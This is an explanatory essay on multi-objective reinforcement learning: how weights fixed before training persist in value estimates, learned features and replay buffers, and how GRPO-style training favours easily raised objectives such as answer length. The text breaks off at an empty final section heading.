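# Fixing objective weights before training: consequences for later value revision

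## Objectives, weights and when they are combined

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number that grades what happened, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher numbers over time. Engineers use it to control robots and industrial plant, and to adjust language models after their initial training. They usually want several things at once. A reservoir controller, for example, should generate power, supply farmers and prevent floods. Engineers commonly decide before training how much each aim counts, add everything into one grade, and train the system on the total. If the priorities later change or prove mistaken, somebody has to alter a system that learned from the old total. The difficulty of doing so depends partly on when the separate aims were combined into a single number.

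### Reward, policy and value

The system that learns is called the agent, and everything it acts on is called its environment. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the standard model. At each time step the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and the environment is in a new state. The return is the sum of the rewards from some point onwards. If a task has no natural end, each reward is multiplied by a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay after the first, so the return is R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on.

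A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. Formally, it assigns a probability to each action in each state, and in modern systems it is usually a neural network. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Many algorithms do this by learning value estimates called Q-values. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the predicted return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy can act well by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

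The chapter also gives a small example of a trade-off settled in advance. A robot collects empty drink cans in an office and earns +1 for each can. If its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it, it gets −3. Whoever chose those numbers decided, before the robot started learning, that one rescue cancels out three cans.

### Several objectives in one number

An objective is one thing the designers want the system to achieve or avoid, and it has its own reward signal. The can example has two objectives, which the designer merged before the robot received anything. A vector reward instead keeps objectives separate, as a list with one number for each. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) builds the whole subject on this one change to the standard model. When the reward is a list, the return and the value estimates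 are lists too. Each entry in a list of value estimates is called a component value, and it is a prediction for one objective alone.

A list does not tell the agent what to do, because one policy may be better on one objective and worse on another. Something has to turn the list into a single number, and that step is scalarisation. The simplest form is linear scalarisation, a weighted sum:

r = w · r_vec = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_d r_d

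Here r_vec is the vector reward, d is the number of objectives, and each weight wᵢ sets how much one unit of objective i contributes. Hayes and colleagues use positive weights that sum to 1. Other scales work equally well, since multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change how policies rank.

A hypothetical delivery robot has two objectives, delivering parcels and avoiding breakages. Each trip starts at a junction, where Left leads to a second junction with a choice between routes A and B, and Right leads only to route C. A delivered parcel is worth 1. The operator first sets the penalty for a breakage at 0.5 and later raises it to 1.25.

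| Route | Parcels | Breakages | Score, breakage at 0.5 | Score, breakage at 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then A | 10 | 6 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Left, then B | 7 | 2 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Right, to C | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

With each breakage counted as −1, the vector returns for routes A, B and C are (10, −6), (7, −2) and (4, 0). No route beats another on both objectives, so ranking them requires a weight on breakages. Route A is best when that weight is below 0.75, B is best between 0.75 and 1.5, and C is best above 1.5. The operator's change of weight moves the best route from A to B. The best first move is Left under both weights, and only the choice at the second junction changes.

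The same figures show that an objective's weight differs from its influence, meaning how much the objective changes what the system does. If the operator raises the price from 0.5 to 0.7, the weight on breakages grows by 40 per cent, but the robot should still take route A. Raising it again to 0.8 makes B the best route and prevents four breakages a trip. Hayes and colleagues warn engineers that results need not change in proportion to weights. In their example from power production, doubling the reward for output will not generally double the output.

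Under linear scalarisation, weighting the rewards at every step and then adding them up gives the same total as adding up the rewards for each objective and then weighting the sums. An engineer can therefore use any ordinary single-objective algorithm on the weighted reward, as *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) notes. For any given weights, the best route is also the same whether the weighting happens early or late. However, the timing determines what else the trained system has available when the weights change.

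### Three moments at which to set the trade-off

Most designers set the weights in the reward, before training. In the water reservoir example from Hayes and colleagues, the engineers attach a large penalty to a flood, a reward to each unit of power and a smaller penalty to each step on which farmers go short. The engineers then run the training, watch the resulting behaviour, and rewrite the numbers if they dislike it. Hayes and colleagues call this a "semi-blind manual process", since the engineers see only the policies that their own guesses produce. They also object that the engineers have to guess someone else's preferences, such as those of the government responsible for the reservoir. In the delivery example, a robot trained this way would receive a reward of 7 for a trip along route A, with no separate count of parcels and breakages.

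A designer can instead train a weight-conditioned policy, a single policy that takes the weights as input alongside the state and acts accordingly. The delivery robot would make practice trips under many different weights on breakage, with the current weight given as input, and would learn to take A when the weight is low and B when it is higher. Developers have also applied this idea to language models. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, a short review by Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), cites work by Kaiwen Wang and colleagues that conditions a model on preference weights for three qualities of a text summary. An operator can change the weights after training, but the policy can be expected to respond well only if training covered the relevant range.

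The weights can also be applied when the robot acts. The robot learns a separate value for each objective, such as the expected number of parcels and of breakages for each available move, and multiplies these values by the current weights when it has to choose. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley explain that ordinary reinforcement learning scalarises the reward outside the agent, before the agent receives it, whereas here the agent receives a vector reward and scalarises it internally. In another version, the designers train a set of policies in advance, each best for some weighting, and an operator picks one at run time. Late weighting works to the extent that the stored values or policies are accurate for the behaviour that the new weights call for.

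Early weighting can still be appropriate. Hayes and colleagues recommend learning a single policy when preferences are known in advance and unlikely to change, and a set of policies only when preferences are unknown, disputed or likely to shift. Learning a set takes more computation, and the amount grows with the number of objectives.

### Three kinds of value revision

Value revision is a deliberate later change to the weights, the list of objectives, or the rule that combines them. It differs from a change in the environment. If roadworks close route A, the robot's environment changes while its priorities stay the same. If the operator changes the weight on breakages, every route still yields the same parcels and breakages, but the operator values those results differently.

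The mildest kind of revision changes only the weights and keeps the same objectives, as in the move from 0.5 to 1.25. Everything relevant to the decision was already measurable during training, whether or not the designers recorded it separately.

A changed preference may require only a different choice of policy, but a newly identified objective may require changes to the system itself. Hayes and colleagues imagine an agent that controls traffic in part of a city, with pollution as one of its objectives. After deployment, a map of the results shows high pollution around a school. The remedy is to split the pollution objective in two, one for the area as a whole and one for sensitive places. Changing the old weights cannot achieve this, because the old signal did not distinguish pollution near the school from pollution anywhere else. Even a system that kept its objectives separate would have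 no component value for an objective it never received. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) acknowledge this limit in *Scalar reward is not enough*, in their plan for reviewing deployed systems.

The operator may also keep both objectives and replace the combining rule. Suppose the operator drops the weight on breakages and asks for as many parcels as possible with an average of no more than three breakages a trip. The best policy is then to take A on one trip in four and B on the rest, which averages exactly three breakages and 7.75 parcels, compared with 7 parcels for B alone. No weight on breakages makes this mixture the only best policy. The weighted sum is higher for A when the weight is below 0.75 and higher for B when it is just above. At exactly 0.75, A, B and every mixture of them score the same.

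If the limit applies to every single trip, the mixture is ruled out because it breaks six items whenever the robot takes A, and B becomes the best choice. Hayes and colleagues illustrate the same distinction with a commuter whose employer may care about average punctuality or may fine each late arrival. The two readings always agree for a weighted sum but can differ for non-linear rules. A rule about each trip also causes practical problems. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley point out that a later penalty can push an objective back below a threshold it had already reached, so the combined score is known only at the end of the trip. An agent trained on that score gets one late reward instead of many earlier ones, and where outcomes are uncertain it also needs a running total for each objective to choose well.

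### The dispute over scalar reward

Researchers disagree about whether a single number is the right foundation. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and two colleagues at DeepMind proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of a scalar reward, that is, a single number. They write that such a signal "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", along with trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They list multi-objective learning among formulations made for particular applications, and prefer the general problem because a solution to it also covers the special cases. According to Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, one of the four, Richard Sutton, was blunter in 2015, when he responded to a talk of theirs by saying that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

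Vamplew, Smith and colleagues reverse the argument about generality. A scalar is a vector with one entry, so a method that handles any number of rewards also handles one, but a method that handles one does not necessarily handle several. They add that some trade-offs cannot be achieved with any linear weighting, and that an agent with a vector reward can act on its present goal while learning about goals it may have later. Such an agent could adapt quickly, perhaps immediately, when the goal changes, whereas an agent that receives only the total has no basis for doing so. They also argue from this that explicit objectives make a system more transparent and easier to correct.

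The argument from counting entries is sound but settles little. With fixed linear weights, the vector problem reduces to a scalar one, and both kinds of agent should take the same route. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) showed exactly which goals a scalar reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between courses of events, including gambles over them, and prove that a reward depending only on the latest step can capture those preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Completeness requires a preference or indifference between every pair. Independence requires that a preference for one outcome over another still hold when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. The preferences of an operator who has settled on a weight of 0.5 per breakage satisfy all five axioms. Those of an operator who wants at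 most three breakages on average violate independence, because that goal can favour a mixture of two outcomes over either outcome alone.

The two sides are closer on adaptation than their titles suggest. Silver and colleagues expect a capable agent to keep learning throughout its life, so they see a changed reward as more experience to learn from. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley grant that an agent with a learned model of its environment could keep that model when the reward changes, though it would need many observations of the new reward and would perform badly in the meantime. A scalar reward can also represent changing priorities, since, as *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) notes, weightings that vary with context can become part of the state. For the delivery robot, that means showing it the current weight on breakages and rewarding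 it with the matching total, which amounts to training a weight-conditioned policy. The designers would have to foresee, before training, that the weight might change.

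## What fixed weights leave in value estimates, representations and data

Suppose the delivery robot's designers didn't expect the weights to change and trained it on a single total reward, with each breakage weighted at 0.5. The operator can later change that weight in the reward formula in a minute, but the old weight persists in the robot's value estimates, in the features its network has learned to compute, and in the record of past trips from which it trains.

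### Value estimates

Many agents learn Q-values by temporal-difference learning, in which each estimate moves towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state. After every step the agent computes an error, δ, and corrects its estimate by a fraction of that error:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions available there, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. Because r is the weighted total, the weights affect each update directly through r and indirectly through Q(s′, a′), which depends on earlier weighted rewards. Once learning converges, every stored Q-value is a weighted sum of component values that the agent never recorded.

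At the second junction the robot stores 7 for route A and 6 for route B. At the first it stores 4 for Right and 7 for Left, because Left leads to the better of A and B. When the penalty for a breakage rises to 1.25, the correct score for each route is the old score minus 0.75 per breakage, but the robot has no count of breakages. A stored 7 could come from ten parcels with six breakages or from seven parcels with none. Under the new penalty, the first trip scores 2.5 and the second still scores 7.

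The robot therefore has to experience the new rewards. The table shows six trips, assuming that the robot always takes the action with the highest stored value, with α at 0.5 and no discounting.

| Trip after the change | Route taken | Value of Left | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| 1 | A | 7 | 4.75 | 6 |
| 2 | B | 6.5 | 4.75 | 5.25 |
| 3 | B | 5.88 | 4.75 | 4.88 |
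| 4 | B | 5.38 | 4.75 | 4.69 |
| 5 | A | 5.06 | 3.63 | 4.69 |
| 6 | B | 4.88 | 3.63 | 4.59 |

From the sixth trip on, the robot always takes B, which is the best route at the new price. Relearning is quick because the problem is tiny. Even so, the value of Left does not change on the first trip, because each trip carries the correction back only one decision. On a route with twenty decisions and a reward at the end, the value of the first decision would not change until the twentieth trip. Replaying stored trips or updating over several steps at once shortens the delay.

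The value of A stays at 3.63, although the route is now worth only 2.5, because the robot has stopped trying it. That error does no harm, but the same mechanism leads to worse choices when the operator lowers the price. A robot trained at a price of 1.25 stores values of 2.5 for A and 4.5 for B. If the price then falls to 0.5, A becomes the best route, worth 7. The robot keeps taking B, which is now worth 6, and has no reason to try A again because its stored value is still 2.5. An agent corrects values that are too high when it acts on them, but values that are too low can last indefinitely because they lead it to avoid the actions that would correct them. Most agents therefore take some actions at random. If the robot chose at random a tenth of the time at each junction, it would try A on about one trip in twenty and would need about sixty trips to discover that A is better.

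Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) describe a sharper test of stored values in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*. Suppose the price rises to 1.75, so that B is worth 3.5 and C, the route on the right, is now the best at 4. The operator carries the robot to the second junction, lets it try A and B until both values there are correct, then returns it to the start. The robot still goes left because its stored value for Left is still 7. Russek and colleagues point out that however well the agent learns the new rewards locally, it cannot choose correctly at the start until it has travelled from there to the place where the reward changed.

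### Recomputing values from a model

A planner would pass that test. It learns a one-step model, which predicts where each action leads and what immediate reward follows. When it chooses, it chains these predictions to calculate the long-run values afresh. Researchers call this approach model-based and the use of stored, or cached, values model-free. Once the planner has tried A and B at the second junction, it can work out that Left is worth 3.5 and Right 4 at the first junction.

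Planning removes the delay in passing corrections back, but it doesn't separate the total reward into its components. If the reward model predicts only totals, the planner must still observe a new total wherever breakages occur. But if the planner's model predicts breakages as part of the next outcome, the operator can supply a new weight for them and the planner can apply it everywhere at once.

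A model can also learn the old priorities indirectly. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, showed this with a test adapted from *The LoCA Regret* (2020). An agent moves around a grid with two end points, worth 4 and 2. After it has learned to prefer the first, the experimenters cut that reward to 1 and start the agent only inside a zone around that end point. The agent cannot leave the zone without ending the episode, so it sees the new reward but never revisits the rest of the grid. They then test it from every starting position, where the best policy is mostly to head for the other end point.

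Three planners did equally well before the change, but only one adapted. It used one-step predictions and recalculated the values of squares picked at random from the whole grid. The second planner recalculated only the square it was standing on, so values outside the zone stayed as they were. The third predicted two steps ahead. Where the agent ends up after two steps depends on its second action, and the model had learned from an agent pursuing the old reward, so its predictions assumed the agent would still act that way. A model-free agent kept heading for the devalued end point and collected a reward of 1 each time. The two failed planners earned less because they mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing.

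Between full planning and cached values lies the successor representation. An agent that uses it stores, for each state and action, how often it expects to visit every other state afterwards, with later visits discounted. To evaluate an action, it multiplies these expected visits by the current reward in each state and adds up the results:

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) R(s′)

M holds the expected visits and R the rewards. Changing a reward alters only R, so the new values are available at once. But the expected visits still depend on the old policy. At a price of 0.5, the delivery robot always went from Left to A, so its stored visits for Left reflect trips to A. When the price rises to 1.25, the robot values Left at 2.5 and Right at 4, so it goes right to C. The best choice, worth 4.5, was Left and then B, but the stored visits contain almost no trips from Left to B. *Predictive representations*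 (2024) gives the general principle that storing the answers to certain queries saves computation later, but provides accurate answers only to those queries.

### How people respond to changed rewards

Experiments on people can separate these ways of storing knowledge. In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) had 58 participants play twenty short games. In each game, participants first learned two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward, and rated which starting picture they preferred. They then saw the sequences again from the middle picture onward, without the starting pictures. In some games the experimenters had swapped the two rewards, and in others they had swapped the links between middle and final pictures, which changed the transitions but not the rewards. Either swap reversed which starting picture was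 better. Participants then rated the starting pictures again.

An agent with only cached values would not change its ratings after either swap, because it never went back to the start. A perfect planner would change them equally after both. The participants changed their ratings after both swaps, much more than in control games where nothing had changed, but they adjusted modestly more to swapped rewards than to swapped transitions (t = 2.89, p < 0.01). They also took longer to respond after the transitions changed. Momennejad and colleagues explained the results as a mixture of planning and the successor representation, which adapts to new rewards at once but hardly at all to new transitions.

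In a second experiment, participants chose their own way through the rooms of a castle. One condition raised the reward in a room they had previously had little reason to enter, much as a higher breakage penalty makes route B attractive to a robot that always took A. Participants adapted less well to this than to an ordinary change of reward, as expected if they were relying on a map learned under their old policy.

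A larger study by Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, confirmed the first result but not the second. They gave 520 drinkers an extended version of the task, set in either a virtual apartment or a virtual bar. Participants had 24 trials to learn the best path, nine that began partway along and revealed a change, and then five test trials that started at the beginning of the path. The odds of switching to the newly best path were about 25 times as high after a change of reward as after a change of transitions. But participants adapted just as well when the new reward appeared in a place they had rarely visited.

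Musial and colleagues offer two explanations. Participants may have planned with a model and updated its rewards faster than its transitions. Or they may have used a map that treats all paths as equally likely. They could have formed this map at the start, when the task made everyone try each path once. The second explanation fitted the choices and response times somewhat better, although the data do not rule out the first. But if the delivery robot used such a map, with equal chances for A and B, it would value Left at 3.5 at the new price, halfway between 2.5 and 4.5, and would still wrongly go right.

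The advantage for changed rewards was much smaller in the bar than in the apartment, and model fits suggested that participants in the bar relied more on cached values. Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen (2024), in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, reproduced the 2017 results in another way, using a neural network that stores individual events and retrieves those that resemble the present situation. The experiments therefore show that people do not depend on cached values alone, but they do not establish what else people use.

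All these studies changed the amount of a single kind of reward, such as money or drinks. None asked participants to weigh one objective against another and then changed the relative weights. The studies are still relevant to value revision because changing the weights changes the rewards a scalar agent receives. After such a change, the agent can still use what it has learned about where actions lead if it stored that separately from what the outcomes are worth. A robot that stores only the values 7, 6 and 4 has combined these two kinds of knowledge.

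### Representations

A neural network bases its estimates on features it computes from its input, rather than storing a separate number for every situation. Its training errors determine which features it learns. When the target is a weighted total, a feature that matters only to a low-weight objective barely affects those errors.

Suppose half the robot's trips carry glass and half carry books, and only a small label tells them apart. Glass trips average four breakages and book trips none, and deliveries are the same for both. A network that ignores the label does best by predicting two breakages every time, which is always wrong by two. This adds (2w)² to its mean squared error, where w is the weight on breakages. The added error is 1 when the weight is 0.5 and 0.01 when the weight is 0.05. If a label instead shifted deliveries by two in either direction, and deliveries had a weight of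 1, ignoring it would add 4. Because the weight is squared, reducing it to a tenth reduces the added error, and so the pressure to learn the label, to a hundredth.

With unlimited data and training, the network would still learn the smaller distinction. In practice, rewards are noisy and training ends, so the network corrects the large errors and may never correct the small ones. If the weight is zero, there is no training signal for the distinction. There is also none when differences cancel out. At the old weight of 0.5, a state that leads to ten parcels and six breakages has the same value as one that leads to seven parcels and no breakages. A network trained to predict that value can treat the two states as identical, even though the weight on breakages is substantial. At a weight of 1.25, their values differ by 4.5.

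If the engineers retrain only the last layer, which turns features into estimates, they cannot separate two states that the earlier layers represent identically. They have to retrain those layers too. The weighted total does not favour keeping the distinction between such states, but other training may have preserved it. If the network also learns to predict the next camera image, representing a visible label helps with that task whatever the weight on breakages, and a network with earlier general training may already recognise glass.

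A direct test would train identical networks under different weights and then measure how well each one's features predict the neglected objective. The closest experiments vary something other than the weights. Musial and colleagues simulated an agent with a reduced successor map, which records expected visits only to places that have already given a reward. The map has no entry for other places, and under some settings the agent failed to respond when a reward appeared in one of them. People adapted equally well whether the new reward appeared in a previously rewarded place or an unrewarded one. The model that best fitted their choices also used a reduced map, but with four goals instead of the simulated agent's two.

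*A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods* reports a simulation in which reward and punishment swapped places after training. The agent had a critic that estimates values and an actor that chooses actions. Each could receive the agent's location either as a successor representation or as a plain code with one entry per location. When the critic used the successor representation and the actor used the plain code, all 500 runs reached the new reward the required number of times. When these were swapped, 148 runs failed to do so within the step limit. The successor representation therefore made relearning easier when used in the critic and harder when used in the actor. The simulation moved the rewards but did not vary any objective weights.

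Retraining also depends on how readily the network can still learn. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues found that agents can overfit to their earliest experience and then fail to benefit from later evidence. In an extreme test, they trained an agent 100,000 times on its first 100 steps before letting it continue normally, and it had still not recovered after hundreds of thousands of new steps. Periodically resetting part of the network to random values while keeping the stored experience improved results, which suggests that the problem was in the network rather than the data it had collected.

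In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues studied a slower decline. They trained image classifiers on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. Each measurement was for the task the network was currently learning, so the drop showed that it had become worse at learning, not merely that it had forgotten old tasks.

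Nikishin and colleagues varied how much an agent trains on its early experience, and Dohare and colleagues varied the tasks. Neither team changed the objective weights. Their findings still make it doubtful that an engineer can always undo an old weighting by continuing to train the same network on the new one. They do not show how much the earlier training would hinder learning after a single change in objective weights, which is a much milder disturbance than 2,000 successive tasks.

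### Stored experience

Many agents store their past steps in a replay buffer and repeatedly train on samples from it. This lets an agent learn more from each trip and helps its network retain what it learned about places the agent seldom visits. After the objective weights change, the stored steps can mislead the agent in two ways.

The stored rewards may be out of date. An entry for route A that contains only the total still records a reward of 7, and the robot cannot convert it to 2.5 without knowing the number of breakages. If the engineers logged parcels and breakages separately, they can recalculate every entry with the new weight for breakages, even if the robot received only totals. Keeping such a log takes little work compared with changing the learning algorithm.

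Recalculation cannot fix the other problem, which is that the old policy determined which routes the robot took. If the robot chose at random a tenth of the time at each junction and otherwise followed the policy it learned with the weight at 0.5, a thousand trips would include about 900 on A, 48 on B and 50 on C. Route B is the best under the new weight, but 48 trips may be too few for a reliable estimate if breakages vary a lot from trip to trip.

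Wan and colleagues observed both problems when they ran their changed-reward test on PlaNet and DreamerV2, two deep learning systems that learn a model of the environment from camera images and use it to choose actions. The task was to move the tip of a simulated two-part arm onto one of two targets. Neither system adapted to the changed reward. With the full buffer, DreamerV2 kept overestimating the devalued target because most of its examples still carried the old reward. It did badly even in a third phase, when it could start anywhere again.

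The experimenters also tried clearing the buffer when the reward changed and refilling it with 50 episodes of random movement. DreamerV2 then predicted the devalued target correctly, but its predictions for everywhere else became completely wrong because it no longer had examples from those places to rehearse. An operator who revises weights on purpose, like the experimenters, knows exactly when the old rewards stopped applying, but knowing this did not solve the experimenters' problem. Keeping the old data kept the old reward in the model, and discarding that data destroyed knowledge that was still valid.

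Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, found a solution for this particular test. When a new example arrives, their buffer deletes only the oldest examples from nearby states. The agent first moves at random to learn which states are close, meaning reachable from one another in a few steps. With this buffer, versions of PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted substantially better on the arm task. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues caution that random movement may not cover enough of a more complex environment to teach the agent which states are close.

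Deleting only nearby examples from the buffer suits a reward that changes in one place. A new weight on breakages changes the reward wherever breakages occur, including places the robot has not visited since, and this method would leave the old totals in the buffer for all of those places. Revising the weights is therefore harder than the test in this respect. It is easier in another, because engineers who logged each objective separately can recalculate the rewards without deleting anything.

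More recent work on outdated experience mostly concerns changes in the environment. The agent in *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) monitors its prediction errors. When the errors indicate a change, it discards old examples and keeps the part of its network that interprets images. A change in the objective weights would not trigger this mechanism, because it leaves the environment unchanged. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), a controller for a scale-model car needed about 40,000 steps to adapt from simulation to the real car, and about 10,000 to adapt to a single change in how the real car behaved. The paper leaves changes to the reward for future work.

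Earlier exploration can speed up or slow down later learning, depending on where the agent explored. In *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026) let simulated agents explore a maze or grid for 50 trials without reward, then placed a reward at a fixed location for 50 more. Agents whose exploration had ended at that location learned faster than those that had explored at random, explored towards the wrong place or not explored at all. They also describe an older experiment in which rats had to find a hidden platform in a pool. Rats that had first learned a wrong location took longer to find the platform than rats new to the pool, but soon outperformed the new rats once they had found it, so experience gathered for an old purpose can be worth keeping even if it misleads at first.

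Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2019) changed the weights themselves in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent steers a mining cart that it sees only as an image. It collects two kinds of ore from five mines and sells them at a base, using fuel along the way. The two ores and the fuel are the three objectives, and their prices are the weights. Seven policies are each best for some range of prices. In the main experiment, the prices jumped to random values every 50,000 steps. The researchers measured regret, the difference between the best possible score at the current prices and the agent's score.

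Their baseline was a single network that trained only on the current prices and did not receive them as input. Its performance dropped whenever the prices changed, and it had to relearn policies it had already mastered under earlier prices. Its regret averaged 0.324 per episode, but this fell to 0.285 when the same network used a buffer that also kept a varied selection of past trips. Over the last 250,000 steps, average regret was 0.207 with this buffer and 0.275 with the ordinary one. Since the network and the pattern of price changes were the same, the improvement came from the stored experience. Abels and colleagues explain that an ordinary buffer fills up with trips suited to recent prices. Enlarging it helps little, because the few useful early trips are still vastly outnumbered.

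The benefit disappeared when prices drifted continuously, reaching a new random target every ten episodes. The varied buffer then raised the baseline's regret slightly, from 0.398 to 0.430. With either buffer, the baseline settled on a single policy and used it at all prices. Old experience therefore hinders adaptation most when a large change follows a long period at fixed weights. This is also what usually happens when designers set weights before training and an operator revises them after deployment.

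Even this experiment is not a pure test of early weighting. The baseline received a vector reward and learned a value for each objective, so it could apply the new prices to its old examples, and its only disadvantage was their narrow range. A robot that had stored only total rewards would also have had outdated rewards, and would probably have done worse.

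## Why training settles on the objective that is easiest to raise

In the examples so far, the delivery robot learned the route that its weights favoured. Training often leads to a different result, because a learning algorithm compares the scores of behaviours that the system has tried and strengthens those that scored better. An objective's influence on training therefore depends on its weight, which is the only factor designers choose directly, as well as on how much its score varies between attempts and how easily a change in behaviour can raise it.

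### From scores to training signals

Most of the recent evidence comes from language models that researchers trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close relative. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer j receives a total score r_j. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer:

A_j = (r_j − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

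Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a hard mathematics problem. An answer earns 1 for being correct and 1 for staying within a length limit, with equal weights. One answer is correct and eight are short enough. When a share p of the answers earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the standard deviation of that reward is √(p(1 − p)). This is about 0.24 for correctness and 0.5 for length, so length influences training about twice as much.

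Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved the general relationship in *MO-GRPO*. For very large groups and uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between a reward and the advantage equals the standard deviation of that reward divided by the standard deviation of the total. With the figures above, the correlation would be 0.44 for correctness and 0.90 for length. A reward can dominate the advantage even when its variation is uninformative. In one of their tests, an agent chose among 50 actions and received three rewards with very different amounts of random noise. The noisiest reward dominated the advantage, so GRPO learned the other two slowly or not at all.

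Reducing the weight on length helps less than one might expect. The table shows the advantages in the group of 16 if the one correct answer is among the long ones.

| Weight on length | Long and correct (1 answer) | Short and wrong (8 answers) | Long and wrong (7 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | −1.13 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 0.63 | −1.04 |
| 0.25 | 3.36 | 0.26 | −0.77 |

If brevity and correctness have equal weight, training reinforces each of the eight short wrong answers as strongly as the only correct one. If brevity has a quarter of the weight of correctness, training still reinforces all eight. A short wrong answer scores below the group average only when the weight on brevity is below 0.125.

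In some groups the weight has no effect. If the model has a 1 in 16 chance of being right on each attempt, about 36 per cent of groups contain no correct answer. Every answer in those groups gets the same score for correctness, so only length affects the advantages. The weight on length cancels out because it multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction.

A reward's standard deviation measures how much scores vary across the model's current answers, but it is a poor guide to how fast the model can learn to raise them. Two rewards with the same standard deviation can rise at very different speeds. A model can shorten its answers to almost any question by stopping sooner, while getting more answers right may take a different improvement for each kind of problem.

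Training changes the network through gradients, which give the direction and size of the adjustment for each objective. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, computed a separate gradient for each objective while training a model to be helpful and harmless. Even when two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the larger one dominates their sum. Fang and colleagues therefore partly evened out the sizes. Average helpfulness was 5.59 with this step and 5.21 without it, and harmlessness was 6.90 with it and 6.71 without. The gradients in the version without this step never conflicted during training, so one objective can crowd out another even when the two are compatible.

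### The length-limit experiments

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether weights control the outcome in *GDPO*. They trained three open reasoning models for 500 steps on 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with 16 answers per problem. One reward was for a correct final answer, and the other was for staying within 4,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process and generate.

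They compared GRPO with their own method, GDPO, which normalises each reward separately before adding:

A_j = Σ w_k (r_k,j − mean(r_k)) / std(r_k)

GDPO then rescales the results across the whole batch of questions. Liu and colleagues designed it to preserve information that GRPO discards. If one of two answers scores 0 and the other earns a single reward, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the better answer earns both rewards, GRPO gives the same advantages, but GDPO doubles them.

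On the smallest model, both methods raised the length reward almost to its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, more fully under GDPO than under GRPO, where it began to decline again after about 400 steps.

Liu and colleagues next kept the weight on correctness at 1 and trained copies of DeepSeek-R1-7B with different weights on length. They also tried a conditional length reward, which rewarded a short answer only if it was correct. The table gives results on AIME, a hard competition for American school students. Each cell shows the percentage of answers over the limit, followed by the percentage correct. Before training, 85.6% of answers were over the limit and 55.4% were correct.

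| Weight on length | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditional | GDPO, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 / 50.2 | 0.2 / 53.1 | 29.2 / 53.3 | 12.3 / 57.7 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 / 51.2 | 1.5 / 54.4 | 38.3 / 55.5 | 31.9 / 56.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 / 52.1 | 0.8 / 53.8 | 43.8 / 56.5 | 32.1 / 57.7 |
| 0.25 | 4.9 / 53.3 | 3.9 / 54.7 | 51.2 / 56.8 | 32.8 / 57.7 |

With the ordinary length reward, cutting the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the length limit. Only 0.25 produced a clear increase, and even then fewer than 5 per cent of answers exceeded it. Accuracy under GRPO still rose by about a point with each cut. The damage was confined to the hardest problems. Averaged over five sets of problems, GRPO's accuracy at equal weights was 68.3 per cent, against 68.0 before training.

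GDPO's separate normalisation did not remove the preference for the easy objective. It evens out how much the scores vary, but does not change how easily the model can raise them. In the group of 16, GDPO would give the long correct answer an advantage of 2.87 before the final rescaling, up from 0.88, but each of the eight short wrong answers would still get 0.74.

The conditional reward worked better because it stopped rewarding wrong answers for being short. In the group of 16, only the correct answer would have a positive advantage. Length would begin to matter once the model produced several correct answers of different lengths. With the conditional reward, reducing the weight under GRPO steadily raised the over-limit rate from 29 to 51 per cent. Liu and colleagues report a similarly steady effect for GDPO, but on AIME almost all of the change came between weights of 1 and 0.75.

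### Other tests of emphasis

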